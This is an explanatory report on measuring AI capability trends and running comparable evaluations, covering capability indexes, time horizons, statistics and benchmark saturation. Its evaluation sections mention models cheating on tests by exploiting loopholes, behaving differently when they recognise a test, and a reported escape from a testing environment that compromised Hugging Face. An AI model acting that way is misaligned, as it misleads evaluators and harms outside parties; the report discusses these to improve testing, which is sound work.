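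If B had a score on only one of the tests, nothing would connect A with C. Whoever maintains an index therefore has to keep running some old models on new benchmarks and some new models on old ones, while the old models are still available. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some were no longer available.

The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predicted scores the same. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are a convention, like using 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius, and GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index. The scores of 130 and 150 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

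In Epoch AI data accessed on 1 September 2026, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trend for earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to the models that set a new record on release, 13 of them reasoning models and 10 not. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the current rate. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5, too close to say which of the three was best.

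An index can combine results from many fields and doesn't require timing experts on tasks, but it is harder to interpret because a score of 162 doesn't describe any task. Its coverage also depends on which benchmarks people have built. Epoch AI cautions that the measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have deliberately tried to improve. A 14-point gain therefore may not mean equal progress in areas such as negotiation or laboratory work.

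### The equal-units objection

Anyone who says that AI progress has doubled in speed assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. Similarly, a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets four, but these scores can at most rank the two pupils, not show that one is 50% better at mathematics.

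The logistic formula determines the size of a step on the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve would give those gains different values. Epoch AI's researchers also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 and 0.864), so they could not tell from the data which was right.

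Lewis considers that choice fairly minor, because either curve would give the same broad picture. A larger problem is that the index requires the same shape of curve for every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions. Test designers also keep targeting tasks that the latest models do poorly on. If newer benchmarks respond to smaller improvements, and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress could look like acceleration. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the formula may fully correct for the difference.

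Measuring tasks by human time may not avoid the problem. Two hours is twice one hour, but a task that takes twice as long may not need twice the ability. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, the gain between these two versions, less than three months apart, would exceed all previous progress in AI, which Lewis finds absurd. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, which is large but believable.

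The doublings may also arise because, as Lewis suggests, the time people need grows exponentially as problems get harder for them. Steady progress by AI would then look exponential when measured in human time. On METR's tasks, each gain of 6 percentage points in total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, also has a precise unit, but it does not necessarily change in step with useful ability.

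One commenter on the essay replied that even temperature scales rest on convention. Thermometers based on gases and on electrical properties can each look linear and still disagree, except at the points where their makers set them to match. Engineers choose a measure that predicts the outcome they need and keep checking that it does. This is a good defence of using imperfect scales, but a weaker one of claims that the steps on a scale are equal, because physicists also had a theory for choosing between temperature scales and AI researchers have none. More data can sometimes settle the choice. Chess rating systems switched to a different curve because it better predicted how often weaker players win.

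Another commenter thought that the ECI and time horizons show the same thing in different units, since steady gains on the index correspond to repeated doublings of the horizon. Lewis largely agrees and describes the two graphs as the same picture with a transformed axis, so a straight line on one is consistent with a steep curve on the other. Neither graph can show that capability itself is growing exponentially, because whether growth looks exponential depends on the choice of axis.

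The best reply is that some forecasts don't need equal units. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, says its most important results were the growth rate and the date at which models might handle tasks of 167 working hours, about a month. The paper's simple extrapolation put that date between late 2028 and early 2031. Anyone can check this forecast by giving models month-long tasks, without deciding how much more capable a model with a one-month horizon is than one with a one-hour horizon. Another commenter said that nearly everyone who works on these measures accepts Lewis's point, which suggests that the dispute is mostly about how other people read the graphs.

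### What each scale can support

Both scales can rank models that are far apart. On the ECI, for example, Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 points ahead of GPT-5. Smaller gaps are less informative, and METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The errors in METR's estimates are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single estimates, because a hard set of tasks lowers every model's result. An evaluator who has to choose between two similar models would do better to run both on the same items from the work in question.

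These scales are best at measuring trends. Time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error in one model's horizon has little effect on the long-run rate. A published rate should include the version of the task set, since changing the version moved the doubling time from 165 days to 131. For the ECI, it should include the date of the data, because new results can change the estimates for old models. If a trend has changed, the report should give the rates before and after in ECI points or horizon doublings, without describing the change as one in "capability".

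The size of a capability gain is meaningful only in terms of tasks. An evaluator can say that a model's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks went from one hour to two, but not that the model became twice as capable. A gain on the ECI should likewise be converted into an expected change in score on a named benchmark, since the same gain might add 20 percentage points on one test and almost nothing on another that is nearly saturated.

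An employer can't use either scale to decide when to stop checking a model's work. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, or the faults would hide the result. METR's set is much too small for that, with 228 tasks ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

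## Running and reporting tests so that results can be compared

Errors in individual tests carry over into any scale built from them. For example, Epoch AI's software upgrade raised the SWE-bench Verified scores of models that had not changed. Evaluators can compare results only if they run a test the same way or record what they did differently.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to running and reporting tests so that results can be compared. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they renamed it after talks in San Diego in December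 2025, when the UK became coordinator.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from CAISI, the US centre within NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a first draft for comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's news list still showed no final version, so the January draft appears to be current.

Both documents cover tests graded by software or an AI model. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, according to NIST's draft, such tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. The Network leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guides, although many of its practices also apply to agent tests.

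### What to hold constant and what to tune

Evaluators should grade every model with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to find out. A company that will use one fixed prompt for customer service should test every model with that prompt. A government that wants to know whether any of those models could help with a cyberattack needs to see each model's best performance, and a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

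Even a fixed prompt can favour one model by accident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes agents that failed or acted differently when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An evaluator can guard against this by using several wordings and reporting how much the scores vary.

Evaluators who tune the prompts for each model should put the same effort into each one. Otherwise a model that got three days of tuning may beat one that got an hour only because of the extra tuning. A reasonable rule would be to allow each model the same number of prompt versions and the same computing budget. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded, which lets readers see whether one model got more help.

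Testers need to take particular care with reasoning effort, which is how much working a model writes out before it answers, because more effort generally raises both scores and costs. The effect on scores can be especially large in advanced mathematics. Suppose model A scores 70% at $1 per item and model B scores 74% at $10. At $1 per item, B might score below A. Reporting both models' scores at several budgets would show whether it does.

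The number of attempts also affects whether results can be compared. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The 30% figure describes typical use, while the 83% figure describes use by someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

Other settings are easier to overlook. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how providers batch requests. Two providers may also serve the same model with different text length limits or numerical precision. The evaluator should record the provider, these settings, and whether safeguards were on.

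### Separate items for tuning and for the final score

According to the Network, one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the items used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the evaluator reports the highest score, it will be five to six points too high on average because of chance alone.

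To prevent this, evaluators should divide the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five items for experimenting by hand and seeing how the model responds.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items, which nobody looks at during tuning and which produce the final score.

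Developers can also tune their models on a test's items, deliberately or not, if those items are public. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, offers some protection. It grades models on data that outsiders don't have, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme will start with large vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

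### Running the test

The evaluator should start with a small run to check that the software works, the logs are complete and the scores are plausible. Larger runs can follow as the evaluator fixes faults. Standard software such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot reduces the risk of errors in custom code and makes the test easier for others to repeat. Each version of the test needs its own number so that readers can trace a score to the code that produced it.

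If a program can't check the answers, an AI model often grades them against a rubric. Evaluators have to check its grades against human grades, and they should use answers from every model in the comparison. Suppose the grader passes 10% of bad answers and fails 5% of good ones. A model with a true success rate of 70% would score 69.5%, so the grader would seem accurate. But a model with a true rate of 30% would score 35.5%, and the measured gap between the two models would be 34 points instead of 40. Adding more test items would not correct this error.

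Human marks can also help correct the score. One method the Network suggests is prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human marks with many automatic ones. If the automatic grader passes 76% of 1,000 answers, and its pass rate is 6 percentage points higher than people's on a random 100 that both marked, the corrected estimate is 70%. This estimate is less certain than a score from 1,000 human marks because the correction is based on only 100.

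Full logs should include what the model received and produced, what it did with any tools and how the grader judged the result. They should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, with a label showing whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final score. Evaluators can then regrade old answers even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Evaluators can also use logs to see how models fail. Princeton University researchers used an AI model to check full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, for violations of rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

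### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model passes 140 of 200 items, or 70%. If the items are a random sample of the questions the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, in each direction, so it runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. The evaluator would need four times as many items to halve the margin.

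The three-way split therefore leaves fewer items for the final score, which widens the margin of error. If an evaluator has 200 items and keeps 50 for the final score, the margin is about 13 points. Keeping 200 for the final score at the same ratio would take 800 items. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of items in the tuning set matters more than its share of the total. With 1,000 items, an evaluator could tune on 100 and keep nearly 900 for the final score, for a margin of about 3 points.

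Comparing two models adds a second source of error. If two models score about 70% on separate samples of 200 items, the standard error of the gap is √(0.032² + 0.032²), or about 0.046. The margin of error for the gap is about 9 points, so a 7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The margin is usually smaller if both models take the same items and the evaluator compares them item by item, which is known as pairing. In this invented example, model A scores 73.5% and model B scores 66.5%:

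| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 123 items | 24 items |
| **A fails** | 10 items | 43 items |

The models had the same result on 166 items, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 34, of which A passed 24 and B passed 10. The 34 items are 17% of the set, and the margin for the 7-point gap is:

1.96 × √((0.17 − 0.07²) / 200) ≈ 0.056

The interval for A's lead is about 1.4 to 12.6 points, so A is probably better. Treating the same scores as unpaired would give an interval from −2 to 16 points, which includes zero.

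Pairing narrows the interval because both models tend to fail the same hard items. If the sample happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the effect. If the models' successes were unrelated, the models would get different results on about 84 of the 200 items, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap ignores all this. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute, describes two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89% for the lower score. The guide says that because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better.

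That conclusion is right for these scores even with pairing. In the most favourable case, the second model would correctly answer every question the first did, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. But for models A and B above, the paired results do favour A, even though the intervals also overlap.

Running each benchmark question several times reduces the error from a model's varying answers, but not the error from having sampled only some of the possible questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced its publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

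Suppose a model always passes 120 of 200 items, always fails 40 and has an even chance of passing the other 40. Its average is again 70%. With one trial per item, the margin of error is about 3.1 points for accuracy on these items and 6.4 points for accuracy on similar items. Five trials per item reduce the margins to about 1.4 and 5.7 points. The margin for similar items can't fall below about 5.5 points however many trials the evaluator runs, so adding new items is more useful than running more trials if the aim is to generalise.

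A ranking can change depending on whether it covers only a benchmark's own questions or the wider population of questions they represent. NIST analysed 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly on the exact questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but not on the wider population. It also tried a statistical model that, like Epoch AI's index, estimates question difficulty and model ability together. This often gave narrower uncertainty intervals but required more assumptions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI.

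### Signs that a result is wrong

A confidence interval covers chance, not mistakes. Evaluators have to look for those in the pattern of scores and in the transcripts.

If evaluators have tuned on the test, the score falls on items they kept back. A drop from 78% on a tuning set to 70% on an evaluation set might be a sign of this, but with 150 tuning items and 50 evaluation items, a drop of up to about 15 points could be chance. Comparing scores on public items with scores on private items that are as similar as possible can also reveal whether the public items leaked into a model's training data.

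Degraded serving means that a provider runs the model in a way that makes it perform worse, for example with reduced numerical precision or a faulty input format. The usual sign is a score well below the developer's own or other published results. The Network suggests checking for this with the exploratory set, but two to five items would reveal only a severe fault. The tuning set is better for detecting a loss of 10 points. A low score may also mean that the developer used more favourable settings, so the evaluator should compare settings before blaming the provider.

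A refusal counts as a failure in the total score. If a model passes 140 of 200 items, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% overall but 82% on the items it attempted. Neither figure measures its true ability, because the refused items may be harder or easier than the rest, but reporting both at least shows how much the refusals could matter. Searching for stock phrases finds obvious refusals, but someone has to read a sample of failed answers to find cases where the model avoided the task without saying so.

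A model cheats when it gets credit by exploiting a loophole rather than doing the task, and this can raise its score considerably. If a model cheated on 8% of a 200-item test and got credit every time, 16 of its passes would be unearned. Those passes would account for 8 percentage points of its score, more than the sampling margin of 6.4 points.

Signs of cheating include success on an item that reviewers consider impossible and a correct answer with no work leading to it. AI scanners can search thousands of transcripts for such cases, but people need to check samples of both the flagged and unflagged transcripts. Counting the affected runs as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. It is better to close the loophole and rerun those items for every model.

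Internet access makes cheating easier because a model may find the answers online, and NIST's draft treats the choice of whether to allow it as particularly consequential. Isolating the model during testing also protects others. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A model may also behave differently if something in the task suggests that it is a test. The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its written reasoning, but it may recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this. The Network recommends reporting any such remarks with the results and discussing how they affect the conclusions. If they are common, the score may be a poor guide to what the model would do in ordinary use, even if it is a fair record of what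 happened in the test.

### What the report should contain

Papers often omit much of this information. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough. The missing costs matter most for comparison, because agents can often do better with a larger budget.

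Evaluation cards are one remedy. They record results from different sources in the same fields and show readers what is missing, where a score came from, and whether others could reproduce it or compare it with another score. The US centre has published a template for evaluation reports. In July 2026, NIST also issued a broader draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

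ISED says any report should state at least its purpose, method, model and settings, limits and uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. The invented report below covers these items for models A and B and adds the checks described above. It would accompany the page that defined the capability before testing.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of A and B; provider and test dates; safeguards on |
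| Prompts and settings | Ten prompt versions tried per model; final prompts and temperature attached |
| Budget | Medium reasoning effort; at most $2 per item; one attempt |
| Items | 200 private items for the score; 400 others for tuning |
| Grading | AI grader, version and rubric attached; agreed with people on 96 of 100 answers from A and 95 of 100 from B |
| Result | A 73.5%, B 66.5%; paired gap of 7 points, 95% interval 1.4 to 12.6 |
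| Refusals | A 4 items, B 6; scores without them attached |
| Cheating | Three runs found; loophole closed and items repeated for both models |
| Signs of test recognition | Remarks in 2% of A's runs and 3% of B's |
| Withheld | Text of the items, to keep them out of training data; a government institute can inspect them |
| Interests | B's developer provided free computing but could not veto publication |
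| Claim | A did better than B on tasks like these at this budget; the test did not cover other languages |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, sets a broader standard for developers who sign it. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network's guide notes.

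Internal validity means that the score reflects the model's performance rather than a fault in the test. Developers can support it by checking the grader and searching for cheating and leaked test items. External validity means that the result holds in the real world, so developers need to show that the tasks, tools and budget resemble actual use. Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and get a similar result, which requires the code, the settings and access to the same model. A table like the one above provides much of the evidence for internal validity and reproducibility, but evidence of external validity has to come from outside the test.

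### What the Network's members agree on and what they left open

The members had set out their common ground before they finished the guide. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February 2026, lists eight points:

- Set a clear objective before the test.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat it.
- Choose between best-case and typical performance, and set up the test accordingly.
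- Check the quality of the results even when resources are limited.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

According to NIST, the US centre called this consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including the 800-2 draft. The eight points are sensible but general. Two evaluators could follow them all and still get scores that aren't comparable, because none sets a reasoning budget, a number of trials or a standard grader.

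The members left five questions open, including whether tests should start from a risk model and how to test a whole AI system, meaning an application built on a model. Some evaluators use risk models, but others, such as those running public benchmarks, often don't. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that testing whole systems deserves more attention because people use applications rather than bare models. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

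When time and money are short, evaluators have to choose what to do first. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that the results will inform and asking which results would change it. Evaluators can then run light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. This is a good way to save money, but a light test with poor elicitation can miss an ability that would have justified a deeper test.

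ISED favours openness by default, but would withhold dangerous material, methods of getting past safeguards, and test items that could leak into training data. It suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to developers who need it to fix a fault. There is still disagreement about how many test items to keep private. ISED thinks the private share has to be large to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data.

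Keeping test items secret makes results harder to check, but evaluators can still publish some item-level data. They could number the items and list which ones each model passed. Other evaluators could then compare any two models item by item without seeing the questions.

The members also disagreed on how flexible report templates should be. ISED warns that rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation, while closer alignment makes results easier to compare. A workable compromise would be to require fixed entries for anything that can change a score, such as the model version, budget, attempts and grader, and leave the rest to the evaluator. A multiple-choice test and a month-long agent task need different descriptions, but readers of either need to know how much computing the model used.

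## Noticing new capabilities early

A test report describes one model at one time. A series of reports can give early warning of new capabilities, but evaluators need to test on a fixed schedule and state in advance the trend they expect, the threshold for "above trend" and what they will do when a model crosses it.

Evaluators should test models on set dates as well as at each public release, because companies use models internally before releasing them. They should use the trend to predict the score for a given date, and record the prediction and the models used to fit the trend before the new result comes in. Otherwise they can choose a trend line afterwards that makes the result look ordinary or alarming.

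A lower alarm threshold catches more real jumps but causes more false alarms. Suppose an index has a standard error of 2 points, and ten models a year are all exactly on trend. With a threshold 2 points above the trend line, each model has a 16% chance of setting off the alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 82%. A 4-point threshold lowers that yearly chance to about 21%, but the alarm would miss a real 4-point jump half the time. A sensible compromise is to use both thresholds. At 2 points, evaluators rerun the model on fresh items and read its transcripts, which takes little effort. At 4 points, the developer delays wider use until an outside evaluator has checked the result.

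### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes internal benchmarks. It introduced the method in April 2026 in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fits one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

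Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of trend (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years).

That figure is very uncertain. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. If the error was similar in April and the trend line was exactly right, the model was between three and nine months ahead. Even this range is probably too narrow, because Anthropic calculates the interval by refitting the index on random 80% subsets of its benchmarks. For a simple average, results from such subsets vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. If the lower end of the interval were twice as far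 below the score, it would be less than half a point above the trend line.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, which Anthropic calls the greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so relatively few helped measure its capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put the model around seven months ahead of trend on an index built only from cybersecurity tests.

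The slope ratio is even less stable, ranging from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, reports that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a one-point error in either score changes the later slope by about six points a year. For a single new model, the distance above the old line is a better signal.

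Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview led because it was larger, and he thought it right to compare Claude models with each other. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because it came out too soon afterwards to have benefited much. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the line, which weakens the explanation based on size. Anthropic did not see a further change in the trend but called the picture "not conclusive".

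Scores for later Mythos models help show whether the jump was a single step or the start of faster growth. Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview. The expected gain over those two months was 2.3 points at the old rate and 4.7 at double that rate, but the intervals for both models are 7 to 8 points wide, so the June result could not distinguish between the two rates. By September, a doubled rate would have added at least 10 points since April. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, only about 3 points above Mythos Preview, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.0. Refitting shifts old scores slightly, but this result is much better evidence for a single step than the June one.

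A lasting change in the rate of progress takes longer to confirm than a jump, and different scales may date the change differently. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth on its public index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Anthropic's safety policy covers cases where AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so Anthropic responds to a jump on the index by investigating the cause, not by immediately adding safeguards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It acknowledged that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public.

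Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, since research also needs computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Ryan Greenblatt's much less reassuring estimate that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. The index cannot settle this dispute because it measures how fast Anthropic built Mythos Preview with help from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview itself could appear only in its successors.

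### Replacing worn-out tests

A warning system stops working when its tests become too easy. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If a replacement took a year to write, work on it would have had to begin within two months of the launch, when models still failed nearly every problem.

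Anthropic had a similar problem with a set of AI research tasks. It had used them to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one task, so the set could no longer rule anything out. By September, Anthropic had stopped running the tasks and was less confident in its conclusion that the risk was low, citing both the loss of this test and early signs of possible acceleration. Outside evaluators were also short of hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, although the results looked roughly on trend.

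A harder version of an old test can reveal differences that the old one does not show. One of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up the training of a small language model. On the original version, Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times and Opus 5 achieved 68.5. Anthropic then added a version that starts from already optimised code. On that version, Opus 5 achieved 14.2 times and Mythos 5 achieved 8.4.

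Correcting a test also means retesting old models, as Epoch AI did after its software upgrade. In June, Anthropic found that this training test had been running on different types of processor. When it reran the test on a single type, Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 34.8 to 50.7 times.

Evaluators can't always rerun an old model, but they can link two tests by including some of the same items in both. In this invented example, each test has 100 items, and 40 items appear in both. The developer withdrew model P before the new test existed.

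| Items passed | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy items, old test only | 55 | 60 | not run |
| 40 shared items | 10 | 30 | 36 |
| 60 hard items, new test only | not run | 12 | 27 |
| **Old test score** | 65% | 90% | not run |
| **New test score** | not run | 42% | 63% |

On the items that both tests share, P scores 25%, Q 75% and R 90%, so R does better than Q there even though its 63% on the new test is lower than Q's 90% on the old one. If the shared items are equally difficult and have a slope of 1, the logistic formula puts Q 2.2 units above P and R 1.1 units above Q. This calculation is only possible if someone kept P's results for each item.

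Shared items become less reliable with age because they have had more time to leak into training data. If R does much better on them than on new items of similar difficulty, the evaluator should suspect a leak and remove the affected items from the link.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Early warning would be much harder if abilities appeared without gradual improvement first. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

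Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Some tests give credit only if every step of an answer is right. With ten independent steps, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% and then 99% raises the score from 11% to 35% and then 90%, so steady improvement on single steps looks like a sudden leap. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that gave no partial credit.

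This didn't end the dispute. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they used smoother scoring. Evaluators should therefore record partial progress as well as complete success. Partial scores can give an earlier warning, but a model usually has to complete a task to be useful or harmful. A model that gets nine steps of a cyberattack right may achieve nothing, and a small further improvement could make the attack work.

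### Looking for abilities nobody tested

These methods can detect changes only in what somebody already measures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that a company's testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for failures they can imagine from their own position and miss those that affect children or older people. Capability testers could have the same blind spot if they all come from software and mathematics.

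Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks. An evaluator gives an agent a long, messy, real-world task, runs the task only a few times and has people study the full record of each run. In their first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The task included dealing with Apple's review process, which a self-contained coding test would leave out.

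Open-ended tasks can also reveal weaknesses. Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but on a separate research task METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. Before the release of Mythos Preview, external testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers also saw that Mythos Preview was overconfident and tested its hypotheses too little.

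The main objection to open-world evaluations is that a few runs provide little statistical evidence. One success in one attempt shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often. It is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Comparisons over time are difficult because conditions change. Apple, for example, may change its rules before the next model tries to publish an app. Expert reading is expensive, and agents working on live systems can harm people who never agreed to take part. Open-world evaluations are therefore better for finding abilities that deserve a proper test than for measuring a trend. Once an agent has published an app, for example, evaluators could break the work into parts and repeat those safely with many models.

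Shared public infrastructure could make newly noticed capabilities easier to investigate. Researchers have proposed platforms, mainly for studying model behaviour, where anyone could examine evaluation records, challenge a scoring rule or add a new measure. If somebody noticed an unexpected ability in one transcript, others could search older models' records to find out when it first appeared. But some records would need restricted access, and someone would have to pay for storage and check contributions.

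### A benchmark observatory

Individual evaluators can notice when their own tests are becoming too easy, but nobody is responsible for keeping the whole field supplied with useful ones. A public benchmark observatory could track which tests still separate leading models, commission replacements before the old ones saturate, and store the test items in current use securely.

The economic case comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, who treat a benchmark as equipment that loses value. They express an item's power to separate leading models as:

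d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, so an item loses power once the models' ability exceeds its difficulty. The last term, z, measures how far leaks or deliberate training have exposed the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the item has lost half its power.

As c rises, useful new items become harder to write, and fewer people can write them. A company that pays for a good test bears the whole cost, while regulators, customers and competitors share the benefit. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private companies will invest too little in tests and may favour those that make their own models look good. Esposito and Zhang would keep live items secret but publish the procedures, the evaluators' credentials and the checks for contamination. They also want independent governance and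 sustained public or quasi-public funding.

Their evidence on cost is indirect. It covers more than 1,000 professionals and comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over people's usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that difficult work needs scarce people, but it doesn't show how much benchmark items cost to write. The model also assumes that costs rise faster and faster with difficulty, without measuring by how much.

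Hard test items may be easier to find in mathematics. Evaluators can use open problems and have a computer check any proof, so no expert has to know the answer beforehand. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and laboratory work and negotiation have no equivalent of a proof checker.

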